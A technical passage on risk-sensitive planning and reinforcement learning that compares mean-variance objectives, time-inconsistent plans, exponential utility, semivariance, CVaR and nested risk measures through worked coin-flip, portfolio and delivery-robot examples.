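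Mannor and Tsitsiklis also compare how well planners can do with different information under a variance limit. Knowing the reward so far can improve on knowing only the state and the time, and randomising can improve on both. A planner that may randomise never needs to remember more than the reward so far. If randomising is not allowed, a longer memory can still help, but only because past events can serve as a source of randomness. In one example, the process first passes through one of two states that have no effect on later rewards, and the planner then chooses between the safe and risky actions described earlier, with the same variance limit of 1/2. A planner that remembers the first state can take the risky action only after the rarer of the two, which has the same effect as choosing it with a small probability.

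A planner that penalises variance instead of limiting it does not need to randomise. Piribauer and colleagues prove that when rewards are never negative, some optimal policy never randomises and depends only on the current state and the reward so far. But the planner may need a separate decision for each possible reward total in every state. If rewards are whole numbers between −10 and 10 and the task lasts 100 steps, there can be up to 2,001 such totals. This is one reason that computing a mean-variance plan can be hard.

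Risk aversion does not always require memory. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis note, a planner with exponential utility can ignore past rewards. If it has already received x and will receive a further amount Y, its utility is

−e^(−λ(x + Y)) = e^(−λx) × (−e^(−λY)).

The past reward multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number, so it does not change how the planner ranks them. In the two-step problem, this planner would take the second point regardless of what it received first.

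## Plans that the planner later wants to abandon

A mean-variance planner that remembers its past rewards may plan to turn down a point if it has good luck. Once it has had the good luck, it no longer has a reason to turn the point down, so it may not follow the plan.

### A refused reward

Suppose a coin flip pays 10 or 0, and the planner can then take a further 1 for certain. With λ = 0.4, its four possible plans score as follows.

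| Plan | Return after a win | Return after a loss | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the point | 11 | 1 | 6 | 25 | 1 |
| Refuse it after a win | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 20.25 | 1.45 |
| Refuse it after a loss | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 30.25 | −0.55 |
| Never take it | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

The best plan is to refuse the point after a win, because this brings the two possible returns closer together. But once the planner has won, it is choosing between returns of 11 and 10, neither of which has any variance, so it prefers to take the point.

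The example shows two faults. The first is a violation of dominance, since the chosen plan returns 10 or 1 while always taking the point returns 11 or 1. The second is *time inconsistency*, meaning the plan that was best at the start is no longer best by the same criterion when the planner reconsiders later.

Either fault can occur without the other. For example, if the planner has to decide before the flip whether to take the point after a win, it gives the point up. This violates dominance, but the planner never gets a chance to change its mind.

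The opposite case arises if we replace the extra point with an optional bet that wins 3 or loses 2 with equal probability. The bet has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 6.25, so it scores −0.75, and the planner will refuse it after the flip, win or lose. Before the flip, however, the best plan is to take the bet only after a loss, which scores 0.11, while never betting scores 0. Neither plan dominates the other, but the planner will abandon the higher-scoring one if it loses the flip.

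Wang and Chen (2025), in *Time-consistent portfolio selection with strictly monotone mean-variance preference*, study a modified objective under which a higher return always scores higher. This objective is still time-inconsistent, so removing one fault does not necessarily remove the other.

### Why the planner changes its mind

A planner that maximises expected return does not have this problem, because *Bellman's principle of optimality* applies to it. The principle is that, whatever has happened so far, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the problem that remains. It holds because overall expected return is an average of later expected returns.

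Variance contains the square of an expectation, so it does not average in this way. Let H stand for what the planner will know later. Let S be the score of a plan at the start, and let S_H = E[W|H] − (λ/2)Var(W|H) be its score once the planner knows H. The law of total variance gives

S = E[S_H] − (λ/2)Var(E[W|H]).

The last term penalises differences between the situations in which the planner might find itself, so it disappears once the planner knows which situation it is in. In the coin example, always taking the point gives later scores of 11 and 1, which average 6, and the last term subtracts 5, leaving 1. Refusing the point after a win lowers the average to 5.5, but the last term then subtracts only 4.05, leaving 1.45. Before the flip, the plan to refuse therefore scores higher. After a win, only the later score matters, and refusing lowers it, so taking the point is better.

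The best plan for what to do after a win therefore depends on what a loss would have yielded. If a loss yielded 8 instead of 0, always taking the point would score 9.8 and refusing it after a win would score 9.45, so the planner would plan to take it.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a lucky decision-maker can seek losses, which they attribute to the failure of Bellman's principle. For example, if the planner in the coin example could throw away any part of its 11 points after a win, its best initial plan would be to throw away 5. It would then end with 6 or 1, for a score of 2.25.

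### Three kinds of planner

The usual responses to time inconsistency go back to Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which left risk aside and considered a person who spreads their spending over time and gives less weight to pleasures that are further away. Unless the person discounts at a constant rate, they will later want to depart from the plan that looks best today. Someone who does not notice this will keep revising the plan, while someone who does can either commit to today's plan in advance or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, call these three kinds of agent naive, pre-committed and sophisticated.

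In the coin example, the committed planner refuses the point after a win and scores 1.45. The other two always take it and score 1, but they behave differently if they can first choose a guaranteed 1.2 instead of playing.

| Planner | First choice | After a win | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the initial plan | Plays | Refuses the point | 1.45 |
| Re-optimises at every step | Plays | Takes the point | 1.00 |
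| Allows for its later choices | Accepts 1.2 | – | 1.20 |

The re-optimising planner plays because it expects to refuse the point after a win. When it wins, it takes the point, so its actual behaviour scores less than the 1.2 it turned down by playing. The third planner foresees that it would take the point, so it does not play. It would give up as much as 0.25 to be able to commit in advance to refusing the point.

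The last column uses the initial objective, which favours the committed planner by definition. But the re-optimising planner dominates the committed one, because it ends with 11 or 1 instead of 10 or 1. Chen and Zhou (2022), in *Naïve Markowitz Policies*, argue that none of the three types is superior, because there is no uniform criterion for comparing them.

### Committing to the initial plan

A planner can commit to its initial plan by remembering one number, a target return b. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) explains that the best initial plan also minimises E[(W − b)²], the expected squared distance between the return W and the target. Here, the target is the plan's expected return plus 1/λ, which for the coin example is 5.5 + 2.5 = 8. A return of 10 is closer to 8 than 11 is, so the planner refuses the extra point both before and after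 the flip. As long as it keeps the same target, it can replan at any time without abandoning its initial plan.

The main argument for committing to a plan is that it achieves the highest possible score over the whole task. *Dynamic Factor Model-Based Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Portfolio Constraints* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for investors and cites work in which the committed policy performed well when the investor's model was wrong.

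The advantage grows with the length of the task. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz consider a stock that, in each period, is equally likely to rise by four times the interest rate or fall by the interest rate. The table shows how much each approach improves an investor's score compared with holding only the safe asset, with λ = 1 and unlimited borrowing. The figures for committing and for allowing for later choices come from their formulas, and those for re-optimising come from applying their committed plan afresh in every period.

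| Periods | Commits | Re-optimises | Allows for later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3.05 | −6.03 | 1.00 |

Commitment also has drawbacks. The committed investor holds stock in proportion to the gap between their wealth and the interest-adjusted target. Losses widen the gap, so the investor takes larger risks after doing badly. If good luck pushes wealth past the target, the holding becomes negative, so the investor seeks losses by betting against a stock they expect to do well.

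Strotz thought it irrational to follow an old plan just because it was once the best one. Liang, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion*, similarly object that a rational agent should not have to follow a policy that its future self considers suboptimal. People also find it hard to bind themselves to a plan, but this is less of a problem for a machine because its designer can store the target. It is harder for the designer to decide whether the initial objective deserves the commitment.

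Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz answer the charge of inconsistency by redefining the state as the whole probability distribution of wealth, instead of the wealth the investor has. After the coin flip, the state is then "10 or 0 with equal probability", and the planner chooses one rule to cover both cases. The best rule is still to refuse the point at 10 and take it at 0, so the planner never abandons its plan.

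This view makes more sense for a fleet than for a single robot. If 1,000 robots each flip a coin, about half end up with 10 and the rest with 0. A designer who wants similar results across the fleet has some reason to make the winners refuse the point, although this wastes about 500 points. A single robot that has won gains nothing from being closer to a result that did not happen.

### Replanning at every step

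Many planners work out a whole plan, carry out its first action, observe the result and plan again, a method engineers call *model-predictive control*. For a planner that maximises expected return, replanning does no harm if the model is right and helps to correct mistakes if it is wrong. But if the planner penalises variance with a fixed λ, replanning can turn it into Strotz's naive agent.

In the stock example, the re-optimising investor does worse over 50 periods than someone who never buys the stock. Each new plan calls for holding less stock after gains, which makes a large investment now look safer than it is, because the next plan drops that reduction. With 50 periods left, this investor holds nearly seven times as much stock as an investor who takes later choices into account.

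Chen and Zhou found the same tendency in an investor who trades continuously and becomes less risk-averse as their wealth grows. They modelled an investor who commits to a plan for a short interval and replans after each one, then shrank the intervals towards zero. In a market with one stock and constant rates, this investor always puts a larger share of their wealth in the stock than either of two types of investor who take their later choices into account. The investor also bears more variance than is needed to reach the same expected wealth.

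Their formulas show how large the effect can be. Suppose the interest rate is 3%, the stock grows at 9% a year with a volatility of 20%, and λ is 2 divided by current wealth. An investor who starts with 1 plans for an expected wealth of 2.08 after ten years, with a standard deviation of 0.60. If the investor replans continuously, the expected wealth is 2.50 and the standard deviation is 1.85. An investor who committed to a plan at the start could get the same expected wealth with a standard deviation of 0.95.

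This error arises when a planner counts on later reactions that it will not carry out. A planner that searches only over fixed sequences of actions cannot make this error in the coin game, because its actions cannot depend on how the coin lands. It scores playing at 1 and accepts the certain 1.2. In the stock example, an investor who considers only fixed schedules of investment chooses the same amounts as one who allows for later choices. But a planner limited to fixed sequences cannot plan useful reactions, such as turning back at a shut gate.

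Another possible remedy is to let λ change over time. *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems* gives a simple mean-variance example from 2016 that becomes time-consistent when risk aversion changes in the right way. In the example with the optional bet, the planner would follow its initial plan if λ fell below 0.16 after a loss. But changing λ cannot make the planner keep its plan to refuse the point, because no value of λ makes a certain 10 better than a certain 11.

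### Allowing for later choices

A planner that expects to change its mind can work backwards from its last decision, choosing the best action at each step given what it will do afterwards. The result is called an *equilibrium* policy, a term from game theory. If we treat the planner at each moment as a separate player, no player can gain by changing its own action while the later players keep to theirs.

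The formula for S above shows what such a planner has to compute. Let V′ be the score of the total return at the next step, and let g′ be the expected total return at that step, both calculated from the actions the planner will actually take later. The current score is then

V = max over a of { E[V′] − (λ/2)Var(g′) }.

A planner that maximises expected return needs only one such value for each situation, but this planner needs both V and g.

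In *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, Basak and Chabakauri (2010) used dynamic programming to derive a time-consistent policy for investors. Earlier work had covered only investors who commit to their initial plan and those who look one period ahead. In the same year, Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci extended the approach to a broad class of time-inconsistent problems.

A planner that follows an equilibrium policy correctly predicts its own behaviour and needs no device to enforce the policy. However, its initial score is lower than that of a planner committed to its original plan. In the stock example, the equilibrium investor gains 1.00 over 50 periods, while the committed investor gains 3.05. *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2012) treats the choice between the two approaches as a matter of the investor's preferences.

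An equilibrium policy can also violate dominance. If the planner must decide about the winner's extra point before the flip, it will give up the point, because it has no later choice to take into account. With a fixed λ, the equilibrium investor in the stock example holds the same amount of stock whether rich or poor. Later work by Björk, Murgoci and Xun Yu Zhou lets risk aversion depend on wealth.

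When decisions are continuous, researchers do not agree on what counts as an equilibrium. Possamaï and Rossato point out in *Variance strikes back* (2025) that, under the most common definition, the planner may still be able to improve on an equilibrium policy by deviating from it. A stricter definition rules this out, but sometimes no policy satisfies it.

Recent work applies equilibrium policies to more complicated problems. Possamaï and Rossato study problems with several players, each of whom must account for the other players and for their own later choices. Liang and colleagues combine continuous adjustments with one-off interventions and apply the method to reinsurance, where the best decision of each kind depends on the other. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo consider objectives that depend on the current state, such as a target that moves as the situation changes. A planner that resets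 its target whenever it replans has such an objective.

These methods generally require a known model. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) instead presents an algorithm that learns an equilibrium policy by trial and error. The algorithm holds its predictions of future outcomes fixed while it improves the policy, as in an ordinary learning problem. It then updates the predictions to match the new policy and repeats.

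In a mean-variance investment test with a known solution, the learned policy closely matched the true equilibrium after 10,000 episodes. The algorithm also learned faster and more accurately than a method that used random policies. The test was favourable because Guo and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact mathematical form of the solution, so it only had to learn the parameters. In a second test, where discounting caused the time inconsistency, the learned policies varied more between runs than in a time-consistent version of the same problem.

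### Improving a plan by withdrawing money

An investor who has more money than the mean-variance objective rewards can sometimes withdraw the surplus instead of destroying it. In 2012, Cui, Li, Wang and Zhu showed that such withdrawals from a committed mean-variance portfolio need not make the remaining wealth less efficient, and called them a free cash flow stream.

The coin example works the same way. After a win, the planner takes the extra point, sets aside 5 of its 11 points and counts only the rest. Its counted return is 6 or 1, which scores 2.25, better than the 1.45 for refusing the point. It can also spend the 5 points it set aside on something else.

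The score improves only if the planner leaves out the withdrawn points. If it counts them, its return is again 11 or 1 and its score goes back to 1. Withdrawing money therefore does not make the planner richer than always taking the point would.

Černý (2019) shows in *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* that an investor can profitably withdraw money exactly when the best strategy under quadratic utility may carry their wealth past the peak of that utility. This cannot happen in the standard continuous-time model, where stock prices never jump, because the investor can sell stock as wealth approaches the peak. A planner facing a coin flip that pays 10 at once cannot reduce its exposure partway through.

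Černý calls the link between free cash flow and time inconsistency accidental, because maximising a quadratic utility with a fixed peak is time-consistent and still allows withdrawals. A related test from Gao and colleagues separates the two faults by checking whether the remainder of a committed plan is still efficient. The plan to bet after a loss passes, since betting has both a higher mean and a higher variance than not betting, but the plan to refuse the point after a win fails.

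### How exponential utility avoids the problem

Exponential utility, which ranks normally distributed returns exactly as the mean-variance objective does, has neither fault when the planner applies it to the undiscounted total. Maximising −E[e^(−λW)] is the same as minimising E[e^(−λW)]. Let Q(s) be the lowest value of this expectation that the planner can reach from state s, with W as the sum of the rewards still to come. If the next step brings a reward R and leads to state s′, then W = R + W′, where W′ is the sum of the rewards after that step, and

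e^(−λW) = e^(−λR) × e^(−λW′).

Averaging over everything that happens after s′, and then over R and s′, gives the recursion

Q(s) = min over a of E[e^(−λR)Q(s′)].

Since e^(−λR) is always positive, lowering Q in a later state never raises it in an earlier one. The planner can therefore improve each later decision separately, as Bellman's principle requires. Writing C(s) = −ln Q(s)/λ for the certainty equivalent of the remaining rewards turns the recursion into

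C(s) = max over a of −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λ(R + C(s′)))].

In the coin example, the planner takes the point however the coin lands. At λ = 0.4, it values the whole game at 2.69, compared with 2.67 if it had to refuse the point after a win, so its initial plan agrees with its later choice.

Discounting breaks this agreement. If the return is R + γW′, the second factor becomes e^(−λγW′), so the planner evaluates the future with a risk-aversion coefficient of λγ instead of λ. A planner with exponential utility accepts the earlier bet, which wins 3 or loses 2, when λ is below about 0.164. With λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, a planner looking three steps ahead uses a coefficient of about 0.146 and plans to accept. If it restarts its discounting at that step, it uses 0.2 and refuses. It can stay consistent by letting the coefficient keep shrinking throughout the task, but then it will be almost indifferent to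 risk late in a long task.

Even without discounting, a designer who uses exponential utility gives up some control. Expected exponential utility depends on the whole distribution of returns, so the designer can no longer describe the trade-off with just a mean and a variance. If very large losses are not rare enough, the expected utility is minus infinity for every positive λ, and the planner cannot rank the plans that risk them. Because past rewards do not affect the planner's choices, a robot that needs 100 points to avoid failure will not become more careful when it has 99 unless the rewards include a penalty for failure.

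With exponential utility, the planner also no longer values consistency for its own sake, so this approach would not suit the manufacturer in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, who wants components to be alike.

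## Penalising bad outcomes only

Using variance to measure risk penalises unusually good returns as well as unusually bad ones. This suits a manufacturer who wants every component to be alike, but a delivery customer doesn't mind if a parcel arrives early. Measures of *downside risk* count only returns that fall below a target or in the worst part of the distribution.

Two plans show the difference:

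- the rare-loss plan returns 11 with a probability of 90%, and 1 otherwise;
- the rare-gain plan returns 9 with a probability of 90%, and 19 otherwise.

Both plans have a mean of 10 and a variance of 9, so the mean-variance objective gives them the same score for every λ. At λ = 0.1, for example, each scores 9.55.

### Falling short of a target

Markowitz himself suggested an alternative to variance in 1959. The *semivariance* below a target t is the average squared shortfall:

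E[max(t − W, 0)²].

Returns at or above the target add nothing to the semivariance. With a target of 10, the rare-loss plan has a semivariance of 0.1 × 9² = 8.1, and the rare-gain plan has a semivariance of 0.9 × 1² = 0.9. If returns are symmetric, the semivariance below the mean is half the variance, so a designer who switches from variance to semivariance has to double λ to keep the same penalty.

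In 1977, Peter Fishburn studied a more general measure, the *lower partial moment* of order n, which replaces the square with the nth power. With a target of 10, the two plans compare as follows.

| Order | What it measures | Rare loss | Rare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probability of missing the target | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Average shortfall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Semivariance | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Average cubed shortfall | 72.9 | 0.9 |

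The order determines which plan looks riskier. At order 0, the rare-loss plan looks safer because it misses the target less often, no matter how large the miss is. Ignoring the size of the miss can be reasonable when there is a hard deadline. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) maximises the probability that the return reaches a threshold, and uses this to find the route most likely to arrive within a time budget. But a planner with this objective has no reason to hurry once it can no longer arrive on time.

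If the target is fixed, subtracting λ/2 times the semivariance from the expected return is the same as maximising the expected value of

u(W) = W − (λ/2)max(t − W, 0)².

This utility function always rises with W, so the planner accepts the free lottery ticket and never prefers a dominated plan. It also has no reason to change its plan later, as long as it keeps the same target and remembers its reward so far. Farhi's method stores this information by including in the planner's state the return still needed to reach the target.

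Researchers often measure semivariance below the mean instead, so the target moves with the plan. This brings back the dominance problem. A free ticket with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 has a mean of 100 and a below-mean semivariance of 9,900, so it scores −395 at λ = 0.1. The prize raises the mean, so the likely outcome of winning nothing counts as a shortfall of 100.

The *semideviation*, the square root of the semivariance, avoids this. The ticket's semideviation is about 99.5, so subtracting it from the mean leaves a positive score. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) shows how to use sampled trajectories to improve a policy under this kind of objective.

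In *Mean-Semivariance Policy Optimization via Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2022) apply semivariance to the individual rewards of a process that runs indefinitely. They note that semivariance is time-inconsistent and does not satisfy the standard Bellman equation. Like reward volatility, their measure leaves out the covariances between steps, so it is the same for the delivery van whether good and bad days alternate or come in long runs.

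### The worst part of the distribution

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share α of returns, where the designer chooses α. It requires no target return. With α = 20%, the rare-loss plan's worst returns are 1, with 10% probability, and 11, with another 10%, so its CVaR is 6.

| Share α | CVaR, rare loss | CVaR, rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 20% | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | 9 | 9 |
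| 90% | 9.9 | 9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

A planner that maximises CVaR prefers the rare-gain plan when α is below 50% and the rare-loss plan when α is between 50% and 100%. At α = 100%, it maximises expected return. The delivery robot assigns probability 0.8 to the gate being open. The CVaR of its park route is 22 − 2.8/α when α is at least 20%, and it takes that route only if α is above 70%.

CVaR measures something different from variance here because the returns are skewed. If returns were normally distributed, the CVaR at α = 5% would always be the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, so plans with the same mean and variance would have the same CVaR.

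CVaR is easy to confuse with *value at risk*, the return at the boundary of the worst α share of outcomes. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh illustrate the difference with an uninsured driver who has a 7.5% chance of an accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of one costing $10,000. At α = 5%, the value at risk is a loss of $2,500 and the CVaR is a loss of $3,250. If the rarer accident cost $1 million instead, the value at risk would not change, but the CVaR would be a loss of $102,250. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for banks from value at risk to CVaR.

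CVaR has the opposite weakness, since large gains usually don't affect it. At α = 10%, the rare-gain plan has a CVaR of 9 whether its prize is 19 or 1,900. A designer who also cares about gains can maximise a weighted average of CVaR and expected return.

### Changing the mean-variance objective only where it fails

A designer may want to keep the mean-variance objective and remove only its violations of dominance. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) proposes a criterion that does this. It agrees with the mean-variance objective wherever raising a payoff never lowers the mean-variance score. Elsewhere, it is the closest approximation to that objective that never penalises a higher payoff.

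To see how it works, we can write the mean-variance score as the solution to a minimisation problem. Give each outcome a weight Z, with an average weight of 1, and choose the weights that minimise

E[ZW] + (E[Z²] − 1)/(2λ).

The first term is the expected return after reweighting. The second is a charge for moving away from the planner's own probabilities. The best weights are Z = 1 − λ(W − E[W]), and substituting them gives

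E[W] − λVar(W) + (λ/2)Var(W) = E[W] − (λ/2)Var(W).

The weight on an outcome becomes negative when its return exceeds the mean by more than 1/λ, the limit found earlier. A negative weight makes a higher payoff lower the score. The monotone criterion allows only weights of zero or more.

An equivalent definition is the highest mean-variance score the planner could reach if it could throw away any part of its return. At λ = 0.1, the free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of 100 is worth about 0.05, because the planner counts only about 10 of the prize. The rare-loss and rare-gain plans still tie. At λ = 0.2, the rare-gain plan's best outcome exceeds the limit, so discarding the excess raises its score from 9.10 to 9.28, while the rare-loss plan stays at 9.10.

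The monotone criterion never ranks a dominated plan above the plan that dominates it, but it can rank the two equally. In the earlier coin game, where the planner could refuse an extra point after winning 10, taking the point and refusing it both have a value of 2.25 at λ = 0.4. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes a broader class of criteria that always rank the dominating option higher. It also finds a condition under which the ordinary, monotone and strictly monotone criteria all give the same optimal portfolio.

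### What a risk measure should satisfy

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues listed properties that they thought any sensible measure of financial risk should have. A measure with all of them is *coherent*. For a score ρ(W) that the planner maximises, the four axioms are:

- *monotonicity*: if W is at least as high as W′ in every outcome, then ρ(W) ≥ ρ(W′);
- *translation*: adding a sure amount c raises the score by c;
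- *concavity*: ρ(tW + (1 − t)W′) ≥ tρ(W) + (1 − t)ρ(W′) for t between 0 and 1, so diversifying never makes the score worse than the average of the parts;
- *positive homogeneity*: multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.

| Score | Monotone | Translation | Concave | Homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst possible return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
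| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus κ × semideviation below the mean, κ from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value at risk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mean-variance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monotone mean-variance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certainty equivalent with exponential utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean minus semivariance below a fixed target | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mean minus semivariance below the mean | No | Yes | Yes | No |

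The earlier warehouse example shows that value at risk is not concave. The goods are worth 100, and each of the two routes has an independent 10% chance of losing its load. At α = 15%, the value at risk is 100 if all the goods go by one route and 50 if they are split, so the single route scores higher. The CVaR is about 33 for the single route and 47 for the split.

Positive homogeneity is the most debatable of the four axioms. Majumdar and Pavone defend it by arguing that multiplying all costs by the same number only changes their units. This is convenient in practice, because a designer who rescales the rewards has to adjust λ but not α. However, the axiom also requires the risk to exactly double when the stakes really do double, while someone with exponential utility would find the larger gamble more than twice as bad. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh describe a wider class of *convex* risk measures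 that drops this axiom.

Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms for robots, both of which CVaR satisfies. Plans with the same distribution of costs must get the same score, and combining two costs that always rise and fall together must bring no diversification benefit.

### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

CVaR is also the expected return under the worst of a particular set of models. The *likelihood ratio* Z of an alternative model is the probability it gives an outcome, divided by the probability under the planner's own model. The expected return under the alternative is E[ZW]. Suppose that Z can never exceed 1/α. Since Z averages 1, for any number b,

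E[ZW] = b − E[Z(b − W)] ≥ b − (1/α)E[max(b − W, 0)].

The two sides are equal if b is the value at risk and the alternative model multiplies the probability of the worst α share by 1/α, leaving no probability for anything else. The expected return under this model is the mean of the worst α share. Therefore

CVaR_α(W) = min over 0 ≤ Z ≤ 1/α of E[ZW] = max over b of { b − (1/α)E[max(b − W, 0)] }.

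For example, at α = 20% the alternative model can make an outcome up to five times as likely. It raises the chance of the rare loss from 10% to 50%, which gives an expected return of 6, as before. Every coherent measure has a similar form, with its own set of alternative models. The mean-variance objective penalises changes to the probabilities instead of capping them.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this result to sequences of decisions. An imaginary adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors it chooses, but the product of the factors along any trajectory must not exceed 1/α. The lowest expected return the adversary can cause equals the CVaR. Because the limit applies to the whole trajectory, the adversary cannot make the worst happen at every step.

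Suppose the delivery robot's model gives a 20% chance that the gate is shut, but the true chance is 50%. The likelihood ratio of a shut gate is then 2.5, which corresponds to α = 1/2.5 = 40%. At this α, the CVaR of the park route is 15, equal to its true expected return. The robot therefore takes the street, even though the park has the higher expected return under its model.

This protection is incomplete. If the robot uses a maximum-likelihood estimate that gives a shut gate zero probability, multiplying by any likelihood ratio leaves it at zero, so the CVaR of the park is 22 for every α. Small errors also compound over a long task. If the model's probabilities are off by a factor of 1.05 at each of 100 steps, a trajectory's likelihood ratio can reach about 131, and only an α below 0.8% is certain to cover it.

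The level α also doesn't depend on how much data the planner has, so a robot with 300 recorded trips guards against the same likelihood ratios as a robot with three. CVaR treats chance and model uncertainty alike. The earlier plans A and B each have an even chance of returning 0 or 20, A because its outcome is random and B because the planner doesn't know which model is right, and both have a CVaR of 0 at α = 50%. A planner could penalise only model uncertainty by applying CVaR to the expected returns E[W|Θ] across its models. Plan A would then be worth 10 and plan B would be worth 0.

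### CVaR over a sequence of decisions

A planner that maximises the CVaR of its total return can also depart from its original plan. In the earlier example, a coin flip for 10 or 0 is followed by an optional bet that wins 3 or loses 2. With α = 50%, the worst half of outcomes at the start is everything that follows a lost flip. Betting after a lost flip gives that half an average of 0.5, while refusing gives it 0, so the planner initially plans to bet. But after losing the flip, it computes the CVaR of the bet alone, where the worst half is a loss of 2, so it refuses.

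The planner can commit to its initial plan by remembering the number b from the formula above. For a fixed b, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall below b, which is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the reward so far. In the coin example, b = 5 works. After a loss, refusing the bet leaves a shortfall of 5 and accepting it leaves an average shortfall of 4.5, so the planner still bets. To find the best b, the planner has to solve this problem for many values of b.

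Chow and colleagues instead add the risk level α to the state and update it at every step. Their method aims to find the best policies for every α and every starting state at once, and they tested it on path planning over a grid with thousands of states. However, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the method can choose the wrong policy. The recursion lets the planner pick a different action for each way the adversary might divide its budget, as if the planner could see the division first. In one example, the method predicts a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and such errors can be arbitrarily large.

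*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which no single policy that acts on the state and current risk level is optimal for every starting α. To be optimal for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, the policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same current risk level.

Some planners avoid the difficulty by choosing a fixed path instead of a policy that reacts to new information. According to *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), navigation systems for field robots have used CVaR in this way.

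### Nested measures

A planner can also apply a risk measure at every step, to the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + ρ(V(s′)) }.

A *nested* measure of this kind is time-consistent, because the planner works backwards and improving a later state never makes an earlier one worse. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, explain that any time-consistent measure that also satisfies monotonicity, translation and a simple normalisation must be nested.

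The value that nested CVaR gives is hard to interpret. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each paying 1 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise. The mean of the worst 10% of totals is about 7.2. Nested CVaR at the same level gives 0, because it takes the worst 10% at each step. That is the total when all ten steps fail, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

Chow and colleagues call nested measures very conservative for this reason, but nesting can also make a planner less cautious. On the earlier route with ten gates, each gate is open with a probability of 95%. If the reward is 1 when every gate is open and 0 otherwise, the chance of failure is about 40%, so the CVaR of the total at α = 1/3 is 0. Nested CVaR gives 0.85 at the last gate and 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, for the whole route. A designer who sets α for each step therefore cannot easily tell how cautious the planner will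 be overall. Without discounting, exponential utility avoids this problem because applying it at every step gives the same result as applying it to the total.

Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a nested measure that is easier to learn. In terms of returns, the planner draws N possible next states, takes the lowest of their values, and averages this over many such draws. With N = 2, the result equals the mean minus the Gini deviation, so the rare-loss and rare-gain plans are both worth 9.1. With N = 3, they are worth 8.29 and 9.01 respectively. The guarantee for their learning method weakens quickly as tasks get longer, because its bound on the total loss during learning includes a factor of N^(H−1) for a task with H steps. For ten steps and N = 2, this factor is 512. Their measure may do much better in practice, but they note that exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable in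 general.

### Learning from rare outcomes

A planner has little data about the worst outcomes. The usual way to learn a CVaR policy is to sample trajectories, keep the worst fraction α and adjust the policy to improve their returns. At α = 5%, this discards 19 of every 20 trajectories, including the successful ones. If the remaining trajectories all have the same return, they don't show how to improve the policy.

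*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a quantile update to the usual CVaR update. CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the worst α share of outcomes, and quantiles satisfy a recursion that makes it possible to learn from every trajectory. Both updates have the same objective, and the designer can reduce the weight on the quantile update to zero over time.

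They tested this method on three simulated tasks, with ten random seeds and 20 trajectories per update:

- In a maze, the shortest path crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30. At α = 10%, the usual CVaR method did not learn a reasonable policy. A competing method that caps high returns earned well but did not always learn to avoid the cell. The combined method quickly settled on the longer, safer path.
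- In a lunar landing task, landing on the right side added noise with a standard deviation of 100. At α = 20%, only the combined method came close to always landing on the left.
- In a pole-balancing task, one region added noise with a standard deviation of 10 at every step. The usual CVaR method avoided that region but learned slowly, while the combined method achieved both high returns and caution.

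These results show that the combined method makes CVaR easier to learn, but they do not show that CVaR is a better objective than variance. The added noise is normally distributed in all three tasks, so a variance penalty would also discourage the noisy options. A test with skewed returns, like those of the rare-loss plan, would distinguish between the two objectives.

In offline learning, the planner cannot collect more examples of bad outcomes at all. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, analyse this case for a family of measures of the form

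max over b of { b + E[u(W − b)] },

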